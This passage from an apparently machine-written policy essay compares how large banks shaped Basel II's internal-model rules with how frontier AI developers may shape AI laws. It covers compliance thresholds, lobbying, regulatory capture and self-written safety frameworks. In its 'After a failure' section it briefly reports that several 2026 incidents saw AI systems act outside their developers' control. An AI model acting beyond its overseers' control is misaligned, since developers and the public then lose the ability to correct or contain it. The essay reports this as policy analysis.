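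The more a bank has to pay depositors, the more its owners prefer the risky project to the safe one. Hakenes and Schnabel then let banks choose between a flat capital requirement (10% in their example) and an IRB approach that requires 5% for the safe project and 15% for the risky one, but has a fixed cost. If only the large bank finds the IRB approach worth the cost, it can offer depositors higher rates, and the small banks lose deposits and profits. When competition is strong enough, the small banks raise their rates too and switch to the risky project, so total risk in the banking system can rise.

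The same model gives a better result if every bank has to use the IRB approach and the fixed cost is low. Risky projects then need more capital at every bank, and small banks may even gain deposits. The harm therefore comes from letting banks choose their approach, not from measuring risk more finely. But the model assumes that banks report their risks truthfully, which the German evidence on defaults makes doubtful.

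### What happened to British mortgages

Before 2008, every British home mortgage had a risk weight of 50%. Under Basel II, a lender on the standardised approach used 35% for the part of a mortgage up to 80% of the home's value, and 75% for the rest. Lenders with their own models generally had lower weights, especially on the safest mortgages. In 2015 their average weight was about 30 percentage points lower for mortgages of less than half the home's value, but less than 15 points lower for those above 80%. With an 8% capital requirement, a standardised lender needed £2,800 of capital for a £100,000 mortgage in the safest group, while the average lender with a model needed about £400.

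Benetton, Eckley and colleagues (2017), in *Specialisation in mortgage risk under Basel II*, studied how this affected about 7 million mortgages made between 2005 and 2015. They compared how the two kinds of lender changed their interest rates when Basel II began, and checked whether the difference was larger for safer mortgages, those of up to 75% of the home's value. The financial crisis arrived at almost the same time, but the second comparison removes its influence if the crisis affected a lender's safer and riskier mortgages equally.

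Lenders with and without their own models both charged less for safer mortgages. After the switch, those with models widened this discount by 0.31 percentage points more than the others did, and increased the share of safer mortgages in their lending by 11 percentage points more. Differences in borrowers' later arrears did not explain the result.

Data from 2009 to 2015 showed a similar effect. Each percentage point off the risk weight reduced the interest rate by about 0.01 percentage points, so a 30-point gap lowered the rate by about 0.3 points, or £170 a year on the £100,000 mortgage. On one comparison website in November 2016, only 0.2 points separated the cheapest two-year fixed rate from the tenth cheapest, so a lender without a model could easily rank too low for borrowers to notice.

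*Capital requirements and mortgage pricing* (Garbarino, Kirwin and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, estimated that each percentage point of extra capital raised rates by 0.10 to 0.16 points, compared with 0.06 in the 2017 version. Lenders evidently price mortgages as though capital is expensive. If Admati and colleagues are right about the cost of capital, the extra £2,400 in the example should add only about 0.02 points. However, the estimates don't measure what capital costs society.

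Only 19 of the 93 lenders in the 2017 sample ever used their own risk models, but they included the six largest, and lenders with models made about 90% of the mortgages. Competition authorities called the IRB approach a potential barrier to entry. *Leverage Regulation and Market Structure* (Benetton, 2018) later modelled the same market, and in that model unequal capital requirements made lending more concentrated.

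Riskier mortgages meanwhile became concentrated at smaller lenders, which tend to have less sophisticated risk management. This is an odd result for rules meant to reward good risk management. Benetton and colleagues point out that the shift may make the average lender more likely to fail but very large lenders less likely to, a trade-off that someone worried mainly about another 2008 might accept.

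### What small banks and poorer countries said

Small American banks had predicted much of this. In *The New Basel Accord*, testimony to Congress for America's Community Bankers, Marinangel (2004) described a large and a small bank considering the same mortgage application. The large bank would need less capital and could offer a lower rate. It could also buy the small bank and free some of its capital, which Marinangel called "the equivalent of printing money".

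Marinangel ran an Illinois savings bank with $210 million of assets, and would have adopted the advanced approach if the bank could have afforded it. The association did not oppose Basel II, but it wanted regulators to add more risk weights to the old rules, so that a mortgage for 20% of a home's value no longer needed as much capital as one for 90%. It also wanted small banks to be able to share the cost of building models.

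ICBA used a study by FDIC staff to show the gap in capital requirements. The median risk weight on home equity loans, which let owners borrow against a home, would be 19% for a bank using Basel II and 100% for other banks under the revised rules that regulators were then proposing. For $100 million of these loans, the Basel II bank would need about $1.5 million of capital, while another bank would need $8 million. ICBA asked regulators to keep the leverage ratio, which limited how much large banks could reduce their capital, and to let large banks choose the standardised approach.

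Lall cites a 2006 Ernst & Young survey in which 75% of more than 300 banks thought Basel II would benefit the largest banks with the most advanced systems. But Hakenes and Schnabel cite research by Berger that found little competition between large and small American banks for small-business loans, because they tend to serve different kinds of company. Where the two don't compete, a capital advantage would win large banks few customers from small ones.

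American regulators required only the largest banks to use the advanced approaches. Eubanks (2008), in *Basel II in the United States*, expected the requirement to cover 11 banks. Others could apply to use them or stay on simpler rules. The small banks' prediction was never properly tested in the United States, because the Collins Amendment removed most of the benefit before any large bank got permission to use its own models.

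The Reserve Bank of India, which had already complained about the second draft, said in its comments on the third that emerging-market banks would have to use the standardised approach because most of them lacked reliable rating systems and records of past defaults. In the Committee's tests, that approach raised risk-weighted assets by about 13% outside the Group of Ten, even after late changes to the weights. Like Marinangel, the Reserve Bank wanted wider access to internal ratings. It proposed letting banks on the standardised approach use their own ratings for some loans once the national supervisor had validated those ratings.

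The Reserve Bank also feared that international banks would lend less to poorer countries. A loan to a borrower with the lowest rating had a weight of 150% under the standardised approach, but in theory the IRB weight could reach 1,250%, which would require the bank to hold capital equal to the entire loan. The IRB approach was meant to require more capital for riskier loans, so the Reserve Bank's better argument was that the formula did not account for the benefit of lending to many countries that seldom get into trouble at the same time.

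### Who has to comply with AI laws?

AI laws exempt most small companies from the duties that large developers face. The laws define size by the computing power used to train a model, counted in mathematical operations, and often by money as well. The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Law | Basic threshold | Threshold for heavier duties |
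|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | Any general-purpose model | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

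The FRONTIER Act counts money over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting itself up. In the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, AI spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, says in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not startups. That fairly describes the audit and framework requirements, but a company of any size that trains a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents.

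These laws are too new to provide much evidence of compliance costs. The $42 million that each American bank expected to spend on Basel II is a rough guide, though probably too high for a framework and a yearly audit. That would be about 4% of AI spending for a developer just above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold and 0.4% for one spending $10 billion, excluding the extra assessments that the very largest developers would need. So even among the companies covered, a fixed cost would burden the smallest most. Such a company might also have revenue of little more than $50 million, in which case its investors would have to cover the cost.

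Thresholds can also become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's compute threshold was that it would cover more and more companies as computing became cheaper. Compute is also hard to define, since a developer might or might not count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead, for example on its yearly spending on AI research or computing.

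A spending threshold protects small companies better, but it would miss one that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A spending threshold would still cover OpenAI, but not a startup that found a similar method. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the government might need a new law to cover such a startup. British mortgage risk moved to the lenders with the least sophisticated risk management, and AI risk could similarly move to the developers with the fewest duties, though this is only a possibility so far.

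### Could the laws still protect the leading developers?

Critics say that rules of this kind favour the leading developers even when no other firms have to follow them. One argument is that these companies have more experience. OpenAI and Anthropic have been writing safety frameworks since 2023, and a newcomer would have to start from nothing when it crossed a threshold. This head start is probably less valuable than it was in banking, where banks kept their default records private and a rival needed years of data to build a model. AI developers have to publish their frameworks, so a newcomer can copy much of the text, though it would find it harder to hire people who can run the tests.

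The leading developers' influence over what counts as good practice is a stronger reason for concern. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework to incorporate widely accepted industry methods and best practices, many of which come from the leading developers. OpenAI also wants the federal testing body to develop its methods with developers. A procedure that suits a company with thousands of employees could then become a requirement for one with a hundred. The banks' associations had a similar role in drafting Basel II, and large banks ended up with lower risk weights than small ones for the same securitised loans. The harm to smaller AI developers from this influence is still a prediction.

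Any effect on customers' trust is more speculative. A hospital or a bank might prefer a developer whose safeguards a licensed organisation has judged adequate, and smaller developers might then have to buy assessments that the law doesn't require of them. But the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed, so nobody holds a licence and there is no evidence either way.

Meta's objection to SB 1047 concerned open models, whose developers can't monitor how people use downloaded copies or withdraw them. Rules that expect such control therefore favour developers of any size who keep their models on their own servers. The FRONTIER Act also adds the computing used in any "subsequent substantial modification" to that of the original training. A startup that substantially modified someone else's open model would have to meet the basic reporting duties if it counted as having trained the result.

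Preemption would benefit the leading developers, because the state laws it overrides put their heaviest duties on those companies. But it would lower their costs without raising anyone else's. A smaller developer that expected to cross those laws' thresholds would also prefer one set of rules to several. That may be why Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, also backs a single national framework. Preemption may be bad for public safety, but it is weak evidence that the largest developers are shutting out competitors.

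A law that rewarded self-assessment would favour large AI developers, as Basel II favoured large banks. For example, a legislature might protect developers from lawsuits if a licensed organisation had approved their safeguards. Large developers could spread the cost of approval over many customers, while smaller ones would have to pay proportionally more or remain exposed to lawsuits.

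## Do frontier AI developers follow the banks' pattern?

The banks' success with internal models followed a six-part pattern. They held the expertise, shaped the agenda early, dealt with a closed technical committee, gained relief from an existing rule, faced weak or late opponents, and defended the models after the models had failed. AI developers could match some of these parts but not others.

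Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. This is broader than Lall's definition, which requires control of the regulator. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured, but the United States had almost no AI rules at the time, so there was little to capture. The experts worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none, and companies using rules against competitors came up in only three interviews.

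Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more confident in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They examined 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of capture. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The count is of reported cases and doesn't show how often these tactics changed a rule.

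### Who has the expertise?

Developers know their own models better than any regulator, and they decide how much to reveal. Experts told Wei and colleagues, for example, that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Governments test some models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in stating that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose.

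The main American testing body, however, is weak. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the body in law and authorise its funding.

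CAISSI also relies on companies for some of its tests. In October, Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI the year before. The benchmark may be good, but a public evaluator with few staff will find it hard to check whether it is.

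Britain has invested more, committing £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models with their developers' agreement. Weak public expertise is therefore partly a political choice, but any government that wants to build expertise has to compete with industry. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes the same problem among financial authorities, which need the same people, data and computing power as private firms but are not used to paying so much for them.

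Developers' expertise is narrower than the banks' was. Banks had records of which borrowers had defaulted, while developers mostly measure what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes such measurements as an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. A high score on a virology test, for instance, doesn't show how many people would try to make a weapon or how many would succeed. Banks could say that their figures measured risk better than the regulator's did, but neither developers nor anyone else can yet say that about catastrophes.

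### Who set the agenda?

Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more than any other kind of influence. One said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Later laws support this. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and by 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring developers to have one. A former congressional staffer suggested that companies want their existing practices written into law because they avoid new costs and their competitors are forced to meet the same standard.

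The idea of licensed private evaluators has a similar history. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. Three years later, the FRONTIER Act proposed licensed verification organisations. *Regulatory Markets* itself warned that private regulators might help AI companies cheat on the government's goals in order to sell them their services.

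The order of events doesn't prove that the companies caused the laws. Academics and think tanks also helped develop both ideas, and legislators had other options. SB 1047 would have let California sue over inadequate precautions, and New York's legislature voted to prohibit unreasonably dangerous releases. Neither provision became law, but the requirement to publish a framework did. Banks had a similar advantage once the Basel Committee was refining their method instead of comparing it with others.

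People also move between government and the companies, as they did in banking. Senator Chuck Schumer's top aide became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves give companies useful contacts, but the experts disagreed about how much the moves matter. In the Basel negotiations, people's careers did not reliably predict their views.

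### Public laws and private tests

The Basel Committee met in private, whereas AI bills are published, debated and amended in public. Federal agencies also publish most of the comments they receive on possible rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used software to find the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law.

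This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, at least in public comments. But Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to agencies, not what the agencies did with it. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Written comments were also less important for the banks than the working groups that helped to draft Basel II, through which the Institute of International Finance (IIF) had most of its influence.

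AI developers also have private channels to policymakers. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the EU Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 participants, including academics and campaigners, could comment. But developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. In the United States, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

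The tests and thresholds that AI laws leave unspecified determine how strict the laws are in practice, and they are much easier to settle in private than a statute is.

### What is there to gain?

Developers had no earlier safety requirement to reduce, so writing their own frameworks gives them no equivalent of the banks' capital relief. They can gain by avoiding a stricter rule or by having federal law preempt state laws. These gains are hard to measure. The Basel impact studies could compare a bank's capital under two methods, but nobody can calculate what New York's abandoned prohibition would have cost developers.

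Preemption would be more like capital relief once state laws were in force, because it would then remove existing duties. Protection from liability could be an even closer match, because courts can already hold companies responsible for harm under general law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers could choose to have an authorised private body certify their practices and, in return, be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. As under Basel II, a firm that showed its risk management met a higher standard would be exempt from part of a rule that still applied to everyone else.

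Ball's proposal includes government oversight of these bodies and safeguards against a race to the bottom among them. The banking record suggests a further problem: rewarding companies for passing an assessment gives them a reason to influence the assessors. The FRONTIER Act would not give developers protection for passing an assessment.

### Money and opposition

AI companies have many more lobbyists than their critics do. In early 2026, six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The lobbying covers more than safety. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on issues that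 included safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Developers and their investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). But much of this money went to opposing sides of a dispute within the industry. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards than Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps finance. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office notes that both groups accept some guardrails and differ most on preemption.

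Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

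These results don't rule out influence. A legislator who has seen millions of dollars spent against Bores may avoid sponsoring a similar bill, and that effect wouldn't show up in election results. But AI developers are divided over what they want, unlike the large banks, which mostly wanted the same thing from the Basel Committee. The research on Basel lobbying found that divisions among businesses made their lobbying less likely to succeed.

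Critics of AI developers also react fast. Three days after Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Hashim quoted several critics and a promise of changes from the company. Hashim adds that employees had been warning of disaster that summer. Speed doesn't guarantee success, since the academics who opposed internal models also objected early and lost. Those academics had no wealthy ally, whereas AI safety groups have Anthropic. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to a group linked to Public First. The alliance is awkward because safety groups want to regulate Anthropic too, and they criticised its draft bill despite the alliance.

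### Is asking for regulation a sign of capture?

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that large companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that when lawmakers rush to regulate a new technology they know little about, they turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and those companies have their own interests. Basel II suggests that slower rule-making offers little protection, since the Committee took five years over the accord and the banks used the time to improve their terms.

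A public request for regulation is weak evidence of a company's motives, because both sincere and self-interested companies might make one. Suppose that nine in ten sincere companies would call for regulation and six in ten self-interested ones would. An observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then put the odds at only three to two in favour of sincerity. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, capture requires a harmful outcome, so a request alone can't amount to capture.

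Banks asked for permission to use models that would lower their requirements. Anthropic publicly asked for an agency that could block its own models, which would be an odd way to seek lighter regulation. The company could still benefit if this power hurt its rivals more or never became law. Companies' private conduct is better evidence, and Wei and colleagues cite reports that many who support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its public proposal, which fits those reports.

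### After a failure

The IIF was still defending internal models in 2016, after the trading models had failed in the financial crisis and researchers had found that banks understated credit risk. The frameworks that AI developers write for themselves have not yet had a test on that scale. In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI systems acted outside their developers' control, but none was comparable to the 2008 crisis.

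OpenAI and Anthropic asked for outside checks before any such failure, which banks did not do. But developers can also change a framework before it fails. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) reports that early versions of Anthropic's framework included commitments to pause in some circumstances, and that the company replaced them in 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A better test will come when an assessment turns out to be badly wrong and a government proposes to rely less on such assessments.

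### Other uses of the Basel comparison

Mehta proposes AI rules modelled on six Basel III mechanisms, including risk-weighted capital, stricter rules for the most important banks and buffers that rise in a boom. As an AI system's measured risk rose, its developer would have to test it more, accept more audits or restrict it further.

One of the measures is "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for how widely people and other systems depend on it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, with factors of 0.8 and 0.5, scores 8 × 10²⁵. If the developer puts the autonomy factor at 0.4 instead, the score halves although the model is the same, as a bank could halve its capital requirement by halving its estimate of loss given default.

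Mehta expects developers to try this and borrows the remedy from the output floor. Standard tables would set the factors, developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could check the difference. But the Basel Committee could base its floor on risk weights it already had. Nobody has yet calibrated the AI tables, and there is no record of defaults to calibrate them with.

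Mehta acknowledges several ways in which the analogy fails. An accountant can't check an AI system's capability on a balance sheet. Investors and lenders don't continuously reprice a developer's risk as they do a bank's. AI advances in weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nobody has a comparable remedy for an AI system that has spread out of control. Mehta also warns that a government could use an AI safety agency to spy on developers or punish those out of favour, a danger that played little part in the Basel debate.

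Touzet and colleagues draw on finance along with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarines. One arrangement they suggest would have developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This would supply the official limit that the present laws lack. They also cite finance as a field where risk modelling has reduced risk. That may be true of models that banks use for their own decisions, but the German evidence shows that the estimates can become less reliable when a lower figure also reduces the capital the bank must hold.

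### Verdicts on the six parts

| Part of the banks' pattern | Do frontier AI developers fit it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They hold the expertise | Mostly | They know their models best and the American evaluator is weak, but they can't reliably measure catastrophic risk either |
| They shape the agenda early | Yes | State laws require frameworks of a kind that developers were already writing |
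| A closed technical venue makes the rules | Partly | Legislatures debate in public, but much of the testing detail is settled in private |
| They gain relief from an existing rule | Not yet | There was no AI equivalent of the 1988 Accord; preemption or protection from lawsuits could provide relief |
| Opponents are weak or late | Weaker, but not late | Critics have far fewer lobbyists, but they respond within days and developers oppose one another |
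| They defend the arrangement after it fails | Too early to tell | Self-written frameworks have not faced a failure on the scale of 2008 |
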